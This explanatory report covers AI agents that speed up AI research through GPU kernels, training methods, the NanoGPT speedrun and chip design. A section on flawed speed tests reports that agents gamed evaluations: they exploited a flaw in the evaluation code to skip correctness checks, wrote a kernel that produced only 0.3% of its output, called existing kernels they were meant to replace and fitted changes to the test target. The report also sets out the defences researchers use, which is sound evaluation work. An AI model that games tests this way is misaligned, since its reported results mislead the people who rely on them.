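AlphaEvolve also improved the way Google assigns jobs to the machines in its data centres. A machine can run out of memory while its processors still have spare capacity, which then goes to waste. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the available machines. Google tested it on simulated data centres, then deployed it across all its real ones. Measurements showed that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Google chose it over a neural network partly because engineers can read the formula and fix it if something goes wrong.

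The contribution to chip design was smaller. AlphaEvolve edited the code for an arithmetic circuit in a TPU to remove some unnecessary bits. Google's designers confirmed that the circuit still worked and included the change in an upcoming TPU. However, the software that later turns such code into a physical circuit independently detected the same redundancy, so the chip would probably have been just as good without AlphaEvolve.

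Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (May 2026) reported that AlphaEvolve was regularly being used to design the next TPUs. Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean said one of its circuits was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that the company built it into the chip. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what to keep in fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. Google DeepMind doesn't report how much the circuit improved the TPU or give a new figure for Gemini's training time, so the 1% reduction reported in 2025 remains the best measure of the direct effect on training.

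### From a faster kernel to a faster model

A kernel that becomes 23% faster can shorten training by only 1% because most of the training time goes to other things. If a kernel takes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the saving is

saving = f × (1 − 1/s)

For s = 1.23, the part in brackets is 0.187. A saving of 1% then requires f = 0.01 / 0.187, or about 5%. Novikov and colleagues don't state the kernel's share, but it must have been about that size. Even if AlphaEvolve had reduced the kernel's running time to zero, Gemini's training time would have fallen by only about 5%.

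A 1% saving on a frontier training run is worth a lot of money but is small compared with the overall pace of progress. If algorithmic efficiency rises 2.5-fold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, ordinary progress raises effective compute by 1% about every four days. Agents would have to find many such savings to speed up progress much.

Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) profiled seven workloads in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* and found that AI-written kernels could plausibly affect between 8.9% and 58.2% of a model's running time. In transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots, 80–86% of the time goes to matrix multiplication in NVIDIA's cuBLAS library and to FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, both of which experts have optimized for years. They estimate that improving the rest of the code would speed up the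 whole model by about 1%, and the share open to improvement shrinks as models grow. For recommendation systems, they project a larger gain of 8.6%.

The 1% limit assumes that agents can't improve the two large parts. AlphaEvolve's 32% gain on an attention kernel suggests that they sometimes can. If agents made 83% of a model's running time 16% faster, the whole model would run about 13% faster. A small improvement over expert code in the largest kernels therefore speeds up the model far more than a large improvement elsewhere.

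Gains can also disappear when developers put new kernels into a complete model. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five agent systems, for a total of 6,900 hours, on 384 tasks built from 47 kinds of AI model. Tested separately, the new kernels were 1.6 to 6.6 times as fast as the ones in use, but complete models became at most 1.25 times as fast. Only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly without further changes. When agents optimized whole layers, 37% of their winning layers failed once combined with the smaller kernels that the same agents had written. In Burtsev's model, these failures lower χ, the share of a gain that reaches the next system.

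### Results against expert code

Researchers often report how much faster an AI-written kernel is than PyTorch, the standard software library for building AI models. Unoptimized PyTorch programs can be very slow, so a speedup over PyTorch may be weak evidence that the kernel would be useful to a company that already employs kernel engineers.

*D2K-Bench* shows how much a measured speedup depends on the baseline. Li and colleagues chose 26 problems for which experts had already found efficient solutions, many of them in software that companies use to run language models. Five AI models worked on each problem for up to 350 steps on NVIDIA's B200 chips. The table converts the models' scores into speeds relative to PyTorch and to the expert code.

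| Author of the kernels | Speed relative to PyTorch | Speed relative to expert code |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 21 | 0.50 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23 | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 | 0.59 |
| Human experts | 42 | 1.00 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48 | 1.15 |

Every model beat PyTorch by a factor of more than 20, but four of the five produced kernels that ran at only 50–60% of the experts' speed. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 also failed some problems, for which the benchmark assigns a fixed low score. The fifth model, GPT-6 Astra, produced kernels that were 15% faster than the experts' and about twice as fast as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model from the same company. When Li and colleagues gave the models written explanations of the experts' designs, without the code, Claude Opus 4.8 matched the experts' speed and Astra's lead over them grew to 43%.

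Astra's result is strong evidence that the best models can compete with expert kernel engineers, though the comparison somewhat favours the agents. They could time their kernels on the same input sizes used to score them, whereas much of the expert code has to work well for many users with different inputs.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?*, gave slightly older models a harder test. They recorded which kernels Alibaba's AI services run, on clusters with more than 10,000 chips, and built the test from them, with 30 types of operation and 440 input sizes. Each operation counts in proportion to the computing time it uses, and the top five account for about 64%. The agents had to write in FlyDSL, a programming language that hardly appears in their training data, so they couldn't rely on remembered solutions.

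On a typical operation, kernels written by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ran two to three times as fast as those from PyTorch's optimizing compiler. But no model wrote faster kernels than the ones already in use. Opus 4.7 reached 99% of the speed of those existing kernels, GPT-5.5 reached 85%, and the other four models reached 12–33%. Weighted by computing time, the best model's kernels reached 10.7% of the hardware's maximum speed.

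The agents did much better on operations limited by memory speed than on those limited by arithmetic. Opus 4.7 typically reached 21% of the ceiling on the first kind and 0.9% on the second, which includes the operations that use the most computing time. Yang and colleagues think the agents lacked specialist knowledge more than programming skill. They built another agent and gave it hundreds of example kernels and notes on optimization. In a small case study, its kernels were faster than the production kernels for two attention operations.

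AccelOpt has also matched experts on a few kernels. Amazon's tutorial for Trainium includes three human-written versions of one kernel, which run at 28%, 30% and 53% of peak. Starting from the slowest, AccelOpt reached 55%. Zhang and colleagues also tried it on 24 kernels from FlashInfer-Bench, a benchmark built around FlashInfer, a software library for running language models. The new kernels were on average 1.27 times as fast as the best existing versions in Triton, a relatively simple language for programming GPUs such as NVIDIA's. This is a good result, but the baseline is somewhat weak because the fastest kernels for the newest GPUs are often written in lower-level languages.

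Results are worse when an AI model gets only one attempt. *EdgeKernelBench* (2026) compared programs written this way with two established systems for running AI models on small devices. On the simplest tasks, up to 51% of the AI-written programs beat Alibaba's MNN. On the hardest tasks, at most 5% did, and none beat NVIDIA's TensorRT. These figures are weak evidence of how well agents perform when they can test and revise their work, but they show how much those agents depend on doing so.

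Human guidance can still make a large difference. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to beat FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4, programs that experts wrote for two generations of NVIDIA chips. They first built an autonomous agent with a large set of tools and reference material. After 133 steps, its code had stalled at half the speed of FlashAttention-3. They then had a person ask a general-purpose coding agent short questions, such as whether a claimed limit came from the hardware or from the agent's design. This agent's code ended up 16% faster than FlashAttention-3 and 46% faster than FlashAttention-4.

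The person sent 162 messages and the agent used its tools about 11,500 times, so the AI did nearly all the work by volume, but the biggest gains followed the person's questions. The group has since compiled 101 general questions that agents can ask themselves, 72 of which remain untested. One case study can't show how much of the human contribution such a list could replace, and newer models may need less prompting.

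### How speed tests go wrong

A speed-up can be almost arbitrarily large if the baseline is slow enough. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists kernels that run 409 to 1,958 times as fast as a PyTorch reference. Such a reference is meant to define the correct output and may not be optimized for speed.

Even a small change to the baseline can reverse a result. KernelBench, a popular set of 250 kernel problems, compares AI-written kernels with PyTorch. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) let PyTorch use TF32, a less precise number format that speeds up matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's chips, and added hidden tests. GPT-5.5's average speed-up fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were now slower than PyTorch. None of the seven models tested wrote kernels that were faster than PyTorch on average at any difficulty level.

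Kernels are also hard to time accurately. A chip's clock speed can change between runs, the first run often includes one-off setup, and data left in fast memory can make a second run faster than it would be in normal use. Yang and colleagues therefore check that the clock speed is fixed and clear the fast memory before each repetition. Li and colleagues repeat very short kernels for at least a second and average the results. Without such precautions, an agent that tries thousands of kernels will tend to select those whose measured times were short by chance.

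Agents can also overfit a kernel to the test inputs. A kernel that is fast for small batches of requests may be slower than the original for large ones. To address this, AlphaEvolve's developers held out half of the matrix shapes for the final test, and Yang and colleagues took their input sizes from real services.

The most troublesome errors come from agents that exploit the test. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had made kernels 10 to 100 times as fast. Outside users soon found that some of the results were wrong, and the company acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let it avoid some correctness checks. Later models still exploit tests. Agarwal and colleagues found a kernel that appeared to run 283 times as fast but wrote only 0.3% of its output. Hari and colleagues filtered out such cases in their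 experiments. Without the filter, their reported speed-ups would have been up to 1.9 times as large.

Some shortcuts give the right answer but defeat the purpose of the test. Many agents in Yang and colleagues' benchmark called existing PyTorch or vendor kernels when they were supposed to write their own. Qwen3.7-Max passed 84.8% of the correctness tests, but code in the required language accounted for only 43.8% of the running time on average. A company that just wants a fast program might not mind, but a high pass rate achieved this way is no evidence that the model can write a kernel for a new chip, where there may be no existing version to call.

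Researchers now use several defences together. Yang and colleagues hide the name of the production kernel and the calculated hardware limit, so an agent can't look up the answer or optimise for the scoring formula. They also measure how much of the running time the agent's own code accounts for. Li and colleagues scan the code for forbidden calls, rerun each kernel on new inputs, and review submissions by hand. Hari and colleagues have a language model check whether the kernel does all the required work, and they flag any kernel that runs faster than the hardware should allow.

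A result above the calculated ceiling deserves a closer look, but it does not prove cheating. The kernels for Muon exceeded the ceiling because they used a better algorithm. Yang and colleagues' benchmark treats every such result as an error, so it could reject the kind of discovery that would matter most for further progress.

The most convincing test is to run the complete model with real requests. This reveals kernels that fail in combination and speed-ups that hardly affect the model's overall speed. It can also change which agent looks best. In *FastKernels*, Claude Code matched or beat another agent, KDA, in every test of separate kernels, but KDA scored three times as high when each agent's kernels ran inside complete models.

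### Tuning a whole serving system

Testing complete systems takes a lot of computing time. *A2Optimizer* (Lee, Jeun and colleagues, 2026) measured how much time testing took when agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 optimized the software that serves a language model to users. The agents could change the software's settings, its kernels and the program that decides which requests to process together. They had 24 hours and a server with eight NVIDIA H100 chips.

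Testing a single change took about 1.3 hours on average, because the server had to restart, load the model and run at five levels of demand. Tests occupied the server for 18.8 of the 24 hours. Of the 17 changes that reached this stage, 11 failed or brought too little improvement. Each of the eight agent slots was idle 89% of the time, so adding more agents would only have lengthened the queue. A shortage of compute for experiments could hold back AI research as a whole in the same way, on a larger scale.

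A2Optimizer replaces most of these tests with a simulation that takes about four minutes on an ordinary processor. The agents update the simulation whenever they change the software, and the system regularly checks the simulation's predictions on the real chips. It also estimates which kernels are worth optimizing by multiplying each kernel's share of the running time by the fraction of that time a perfect kernel would save. Optimizing a kernel that takes 30% of the time and runs at 50% of peak could save up to 15% of the total, while optimizing one that takes 5% of the time and runs at 20% of peak could save at most 4%.

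On four models, A2Optimizer made each chip produce 1.12 to 1.52 times as much text as the default set-up did. Its final results were 6–11% better than those of agents that tested every change on the real chips, and it reached those agents' best results 3.9 times as fast on average. The default set-up is again a fairly weak baseline. Lee and colleagues mention that software improvements alone once increased the output of another model, DeepSeek-R1, 14-fold on the same chips, so specialists might well have matched or exceeded A2Optimizer's gains.

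The simulation could not replace real tests entirely. In one run, the agents proposed six changes that the simulation could not model, mostly to the work that ordinary processors do to keep the AI chips busy. After tests on the real server, the system accepted four of them, which produced 42% of the run's total gain. When Lee and colleagues ran real tests half as often, the agents reached their target sooner but found no improvements of this kind.

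## AI that improves training code and methods

An agent that works on training methods can change the calculation itself, whereas a faster kernel does the same calculation in less time. The agent may replace the optimizer (the rule for adjusting a model's parameters), redesign the model's architecture, choose different data or rewrite the whole training program. AI agents do this very well when the starting code leaves plenty of room for improvement and success is measured by a single number. In a July 2026 study, the best agents gained only 1–1.5% on code that people had spent two years refining. Other agents, given an open research question and no number to improve, completed all the engineering but wrote papers that experts rejected.

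Work on methods could matter more than work on kernels. Chi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI-Bench*, point out that hardware limits how fast a kernel can run and that the supply of human-written training text is finite. A better training algorithm, though, gets more capability out of the same compute in every later run, including the one that produces the next agent. They conclude that most of any compounding would have to come from algorithms.

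New methods are also harder to test than kernels. To test an optimizer, an agent has to train a model and measure its quality. Results also vary slightly between runs of the same program, because the runs start from different random numbers. If the time needed to reach a given quality typically varied by 0.5% between runs, an agent would need about 22 runs of each version for a true gain of 0.3% to be two standard errors above zero. No company can repeat a frontier training run 22 times, so researchers test most ideas on small models and hope the gains carry over.

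### Anthropic's speed test

The most impressive results come from Anthropic's test of how much a model can speed up a small training program. The average speed-up rose from about threefold for Claude Opus 4 to about 52-fold for Mythos Preview eleven months later. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Data Science Dojo reports a 69.61-fold speed-up for Mythos 5, which was released in June.

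By then Anthropic no longer relied on its automated research tests to judge whether a model could dramatically speed up AI research, because recent models had beaten the best human results on many of them. It kept running the tests to compare models over time, but didn't run them for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for those models.

Raising the speedup from 3 times to 52 times cut the running time from 33% of the original to 1.9%. Raising it from 52 to 70 cut the running time by another quarter, to 1.4%, but this saved very little time because the program was already so fast. The human figure of 4 is for a day's work at most, so Claude's 52 does not make it thirteen times as good as a person. As with kernels, the multiple also depends on how slow the original code was.

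### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest with much better starting code. Contestants use eight NVIDIA H100 chips to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed accuracy at predicting text, and the fastest holds the record. They can change the architecture, the optimizer, the kernels and the training schedule. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to under a minute and a half, a 31-fold speed-up.

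METR classified these records by how hard the idea was to find and where it came from. Ideas that contributors took directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast. Ideas they adapted from existing work contributed another factor of 3.0, and ideas they invented a factor of 1.6. Shallow and moderately difficult ideas together account for a factor of 21, and deeper ideas for only about 1.5. One record needed only a switch to a newly released attention library, which saved about 30%.

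The easy ideas mostly came first. Only one of the first 20 records depended on an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

Four of the 77 records credit both an AI agent and a person. None of the four ideas was deep, but one agent, Station, discovered that one of the compiled program's settings had no effect, a bug that people had missed for months. Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, and the ideas in recent human records look about as shallow. The records also don't show the agents' failed attempts, how much computing they used or how much people guided them.

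### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR used the speedrun to compare what agents and people achieve for the same money. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which a person's improvement catches up with the agent's, so the agent is better value only at smaller budgets.

Suppose people need $2,500 to find each 1% gain, and an agent finds one 1% gain for $500 and then finds no more. The agent's horizon is $2,500, because people would need that much to match it. The company saves $2,000 by using the agent first.

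A horizon exists only if agents run out of ideas sooner than people do. METR compares this to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the low apples but can't reach the higher ones, and a second agent doesn't help much because it reaches for the same apples.

To estimate the cost of human labor, METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records, which had taken about 140 hours and brought a total gain of 9.8%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind each record from its code, and scaled up those estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own figures. It settled on about 16 hours for each 1% gain, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounds to $2,500.

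This cost stayed roughly constant while the program doubled in speed. In Jones's model, β would then be close to zero, meaning that ideas did not get harder to find over this range. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

METR then started six AI models from record 78, with up to $10,000 each, 32 chips and five days. The agents' own measurements overstated their progress because some of the versions they kept had scored well only by chance, so METR reran the promising versions more than 40 times each. The reruns showed that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no improvement. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a final gain of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%.

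The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite was a faster way of loading data, which GPT-5.5 found by studying how long the training steps took. Other changes, such as stopping the run the first time the model reached the target, worked only because the agents had fitted them to that exact target. Much of the rest was small adjustments to settings, which the maintainer thought would help little with other models.

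The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR thinks $2,500 is probably too low, because it leaves out the research behind the papers that contributors used and the time they spent thinking and talking about ideas. If so, the true horizons are longer. Even $14,400 is much less than the roughly $250,000 of labour that METR estimates people have put into the speedrun.

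METR's set-up was also wasteful. The agents had chips available all the time and ran too many experiments, which made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. A more efficient set-up would have reached the same gains for less money, but METR doubts that it would have changed the horizons much. Record 78 already included some improvements by agents, which probably left fewer for the next agent to find. OpenAI and Anthropic haven't disclosed whether they train their models on the speedrun. The method also suits only problems on which progress is fairly regular. If progress came as one breakthrough after months of nothing, both curves would be hard to estimate.

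Models may also already know the improvements they are supposed to find. METR's first runs started from record 12, and Claude Opus 4.7 applied later improvements that it remembered. METR found no sign that any model knew the records after number 78. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tests whether agents can reproduce 19 of the speedrun's improvements, with or without hints, and a model that remembers them could now do well without much research ability.

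Newer models are probably better than the July results suggest. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR tested it on a low-budget version of the speedrun. In comments that Anthropic published, METR calls the result "markedly better" than those of Fable 5 and Opus 5. METR also says that Anthropic may have trained the models on similar tasks.

### How 52-fold and 1.5% can both be right

The size of a speed-up depends on how much improvement is left to find as well as on the skill of whoever is looking. Early in the speedrun, a 1% gain cost only about $200 of labour because contributors could import techniques that others had already worked out. Imported and adapted ideas alone made the program 20 times as fast. A model that has read the same papers can apply many of those ideas in an afternoon. By record 78, those ideas were already in the code, and each further 1% gain cost more than ten times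 as much in human labour.

Suppose an agent cuts a program's running time from 52 minutes to one minute, and another agent with the same abilities then cuts the remaining time by 1.5%, saving less than a second. The first agent would look superhuman and the second mediocre, though the only difference is where they started.

The code for training frontier models is probably closer to record 78, since companies have spent years and a lot of money on it. But they also keep writing new code for new chips, new kinds of training and one-off experiments, and much of it starts out unrefined. Agents can quickly bring this code up to a good standard, which speeds up research. However, each program offers such a large gain only once, so these gains are weak evidence that improvements would compound.

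### Tuning settings or changing the method

With much more computing power, agents have beaten the human record on one track of the speedrun. Contestants on that track may change only the optimizer and related settings, and they try to reach the target in the fewest training steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes about 10,000 training runs made over two weeks by Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the best human entry's 2,990.

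The runs used about 14,000 hours on NVIDIA's H200 chips, which would cost $28,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. The record therefore isn't evidence that agents do this work more cheaply than people. The experiment cost Prime Intellect much less than $28,000 because the company used chips that would otherwise have been idle.

The winning entry combined and tuned methods that people had published, some of them during the experiment. In one phase, Prime Intellect required the agents to use only new ideas, and the agents failed to improve on the baseline. They also made mistakes that an experienced researcher might avoid. They sometimes gave up on a new optimizer before adjusting basic settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the model. They kept adding components and rarely checked whether the old ones still helped. One thorough round of removing and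 retuning components improved Claude's result by about 20 steps, a third of its lead over the human record.

Chi and colleagues cite a more direct comparison in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026). It concerns autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's project in which an agent edits a single training file and tests each change in a five-minute run. The agent could change anything in the file, including the architecture and the optimizer, but its edits were largely a search for better settings. Two standard search algorithms did better at that search.

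AI4AI-Bench tries to distinguish tuning from real changes to the method. Chi and colleagues asked agents to improve the training algorithm, or other procedure for producing a model, in each of ten research projects. An agent has four hours on one chip and can test its ideas on a measure of quality that takes little compute. It then submits only its code, which the benchmark runs from scratch for up to 12 hours. The resulting model is scored on a test that the agent could not run.

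The benchmark scores the original algorithm at 0.1 and a perfect result at 1. The average over 29 configurations of six AI systems was 0.166, and the best system, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. These scores understate the systems' performance because some perfect results are unattainable, such as one that would require a model to predict every word of a text with certainty. A more informative result is that 124 of the 290 attempts produced a worse model than the original code did, or no model at all.

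Chi and colleagues had a language model classify 263 of the submissions. In 141, the agent had changed only how the training ran, for example its length, its settings or which saved version of the model to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learned, by using a different objective, source of feedback, update rule or dataset. Those 122 scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Stronger systems tried such changes more often, so the gap doesn't measure how much the changes themselves helped.

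The share of submissions that changed the method rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning setting to 64% at the highest, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. At least part of the agents' weakness therefore comes from what they try, and developers may be able to change that fairly easily.

In the best submissions, agents rethought the problem. In one task, a model learns by trial and error to solve Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. Models trained with the original method solve 17% of the test puzzles. Several agents instead generated puzzles, labelled every step with the best move and trained the model to imitate those moves. Their models solved all the test puzzles. This worked for Sokoban because a program can work out the best move, but no such program exists for much of what frontier models need to learn.

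In another task, agents had to combine 72 versions of an image model into one. One agent first rebuilt the testing procedure, which cut the time per trial from about 190 seconds to 0.38. It could then compare many more ways of combining the models in its four hours. If agents can speed up experiments like this more generally, a shortage of compute for experiments would slow AI research less than one would expect from the number of chips alone.

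### An open-ended research assignment

All these tests specify what the agent should improve and how to measure it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents research questions with no score to raise. They took the questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike the data it was built for.

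For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper good enough for the conference. It had $3,000 to spend on the model, additional credit for chips and full access to the web. The researchers who had worked on the same question for months then reviewed the paper.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had surveyed the literature, repaired faulty machines and run hundreds of experiments almost without help. Their first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the researchers' own early ideas, but they went wrong in interpreting their results. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other agent tried six approaches in its first 14 hours, rejected them all after weak tests, and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such detector was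 possible. One reviewer criticized that conclusion as "a huge leap".

Other AI models reviewed the drafts and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one assignment with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent all the money in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes.

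Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the question in a different way. Some of the core team acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found nothing. Still, the faults were serious, and a bigger budget alone probably would not have fixed them, since some of the budget was unspent. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5, because Anthropic limits what the model can do in frontier AI research.

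How much this failure matters depends on how AI research makes progress. Anthropic argues that big new ideas arrive years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents could automate most of the work without being able to write a good conference paper. METR is more doubtful, because it expects much of AI research to involve feedback that is rarer and more expensive than in these tests, which makes judgement more important. In METR's tests, Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments.

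Prime Intellect's experiment gives some support to both. Agents made progress by combining and tuning existing ideas, which fits Anthropic's account. But they depended on people for new ideas, and once agents do all the combining and tuning, the supply of new ideas could limit the pace of progress.

### From small models to frontier training

An improvement found on a small model contributes to the feedback loop only if it still works on a large one. The speedrun's best success is Muon, an optimizer that set the speedrun's third record. Developers later used Muon to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, which are much larger than the speedrun's model. But people invented Muon, and none of the agents' contributions to the speedrun has had similar success on large models.

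Anthropic has seen an agent-made improvement fail this test. In April 2026 it asked a team of Claude agents how a weaker model could supervise the training of a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor (0%) and a strong model trained on correct answers (100%). Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute, but the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models". In Burtsev's terms, χ was low because little of the gain reached the systems where it would have mattered.

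The speedrun's model is about a thousandth the size of a model with 100 billion parameters, and large models often have a different architecture. An agent that tests only on small models may keep a change that works only at that size, especially a finely tuned setting, or discard one that helps only at larger sizes. If Gundlach and others are right that efficiency has risen fastest for the largest models, discarding useful changes could be the more serious mistake.

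Researchers can reduce both risks by testing at several sizes. In a hypothetical example, method A saves 8% of the compute for a model with 100 million parameters, 4% at 1 billion and 2% at 10 billion. Method B saves 1%, 2% and 4% at the same sizes. Researchers who tested only the smallest model would choose A. If the trends continue, B will save 8% at 100 billion parameters and A only 1%. But the trends may not continue, and testing at 10 billion parameters takes far more compute than testing at 100 million. An agent that can produce hundreds of candidate methods a day will therefore have to choose which to test at larger sizes.

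### Choosing problems and working with people

People chose the problem in all of these tests, including the open-ended ones. Anthropic has tested whether Claude can make a smaller choice, which step to take next. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the person's choice or the model's was better. The judge preferred Opus 4.5's choice 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time.

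Anthropic deliberately picked moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than they do. The improvement over five months is more interesting, though it rests on one Claude model's assessment of another.

The tests also provide little evidence about people and agents working together, which is how AI companies do most of their research. The expenditure horizon compares agents alone with people alone. A researcher who leaves the tuning to an agent might achieve more than either, though in at least one earlier experiment people did worse with AI help than without it. Prime Intellect's agents were not fully independent, because its staff stepped in about 100 times. They did so mostly to check on progress, but one restart led Claude to a method that people had just published, and this method became a central part of its record.

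METR's interviews suggest that an AI agent good only at tuning would help much more with some ideas than with others. One speedrun record took its contributor about 25 hours, with 20 spent finding the idea and three to five tuning it. Another took 16 hours, almost all of it spent on tuning. Such an agent could have saved most of the work on the second record but at most a fifth of the work on the first.

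## AI in chip design

AI agents can now turn a written specification into a working prototype of an AI accelerator (a chip built to run AI models) in less than two weeks. The measured gains from AI in manufactured chips are much smaller. OpenAI credits its models with shrinking two of the main circuits in its first chip by 8% and 10%. No company has yet documented the whole loop, in which AI improves a chip, the chip trains a model, and the model designs a better chip.

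A chip that uses the newest manufacturing technology takes 18 to 36 months to design. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* puts the design cost of a 3-nanometre chip at $600–650 million, with roughly 50–70% of design spending going to human labour. By these figures, the human work on one such chip costs $300–455 million. Sequoia is a venture capital firm that invests in AI chip design, so it has a reason to emphasise the expense, but AI agents could clearly save a lot of money even if they never made a chip better.

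### From architecture to tape-out

Designers first choose an architecture, which sets how many arithmetic units and how much memory the chip will have, and how data will move between them. They then write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what each part of the chip does on every tick of its clock. Verification engineers check that the code meets the specification.

Synthesis software translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Placement and routing software positions the gates and draws the wires. If a signal can't cross its part of the chip within one clock cycle, engineers have to move components or rewrite the RTL until it can. They call this timing closure. At tape-out, they send the finished design to the factory.

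AI contributes at every stage, but the checks get slower as the design gets closer to a physical chip. The times in the table are rough and depend heavily on the size of the design.

| Stage | What AI does today | How engineers check the result | Time for one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Proposes and compares designs, usually within limits that people set | A program that estimates the planned chip's speed | Minutes to hours |
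| RTL | Writes and revises whole blocks | Compiling and simulating the block | Seconds to hours |
| Verification | Writes tests, reference programs and formal proofs | Test coverage, proofs, emulation, human review | Hours to weeks |
| Synthesis | Chooses tool settings and rewrites RTL that gives poor results | Comparison of the gates with the RTL; estimates of speed, area and power | Minutes to hours |
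| Placement and routing | Places large components, tries settings, changes RTL to close timing | Analysis of timing, power and manufacturing rules | Hours to days |
| Tape-out | Helps prepare small designs for the factory | Tests on the manufactured chip | Months |

*EdgeALM* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares software and hardware checks. Its agents improved both an accelerator and the software running on it. The accelerator ran on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The agents went through 127 versions of the software in 19.5 hours, about one every nine minutes, and 705 versions of the hardware in 158 days, about one every five and a half hours. To test a hardware change on the FPGA, they had to place and route the circuit again, sometimes several times before it met its timing requirements.

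Chip designs are slow to test, so agents have to discard most ideas early. *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes agents that improved a simple processor. They produced 29 candidate designs, simulated 27, built six for an FPGA and ran two on the board. A person set the goals and suggested the main directions. An agent that can test only a few chip designs needs better guesses than one that can succeed by testing thousands of mediocre kernels.

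### Why verification takes so long

Unlike released software, which can be patched, an ordinary chip can't be rewired after it is made. A serious bug can therefore mean buying a new set of masks, the stencils that print a circuit onto silicon, and waiting for the factory to make the chip again. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the price of a set of masks for a 2-nanometre chip at more than $30 million.

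Engineers can't test a chip design on every possible input. A circuit that adds two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years. Design Conductor, a system of agents built by Krishna and colleagues, tested 918,000 cases when it built such an adder, and spent most of its effort on testing.

Formal verification avoids this problem by proving mathematically that a circuit meets a stated requirement for every possible input. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) cites a result that 44.2% of AI-written designs that passed every test in RTLLM, a common benchmark, failed formal verification. An agent trained on those tests would have learned from many faulty designs as if they were correct. In the paper's own method, an agent derives the RTL from the specification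 in small steps and proves each one correct. This guarantees that the circuit meets its specification, but people still have to write the right specification, and proofs become much harder for large designs.

Whole chips are also slow to simulate. If a simulator runs 1,000 clock cycles a second, simulating one second of a 1-gigahertz chip's operation takes more than 11 days. Design Conductor had few servers for simulation, so it tested its largest design on a complete language model with a context of only 64 tokens, or a few dozen words. Krishna and colleagues think an emulator or a server farm would allow tests with 32,000 tokens.

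Much of this work depends on commercial software from a few companies, chiefly Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. Licences limit how many copies a team can run at once, so an agent can't simply start a thousand trials in parallel. Factories also share the details of their manufacturing processes only under confidentiality agreements.

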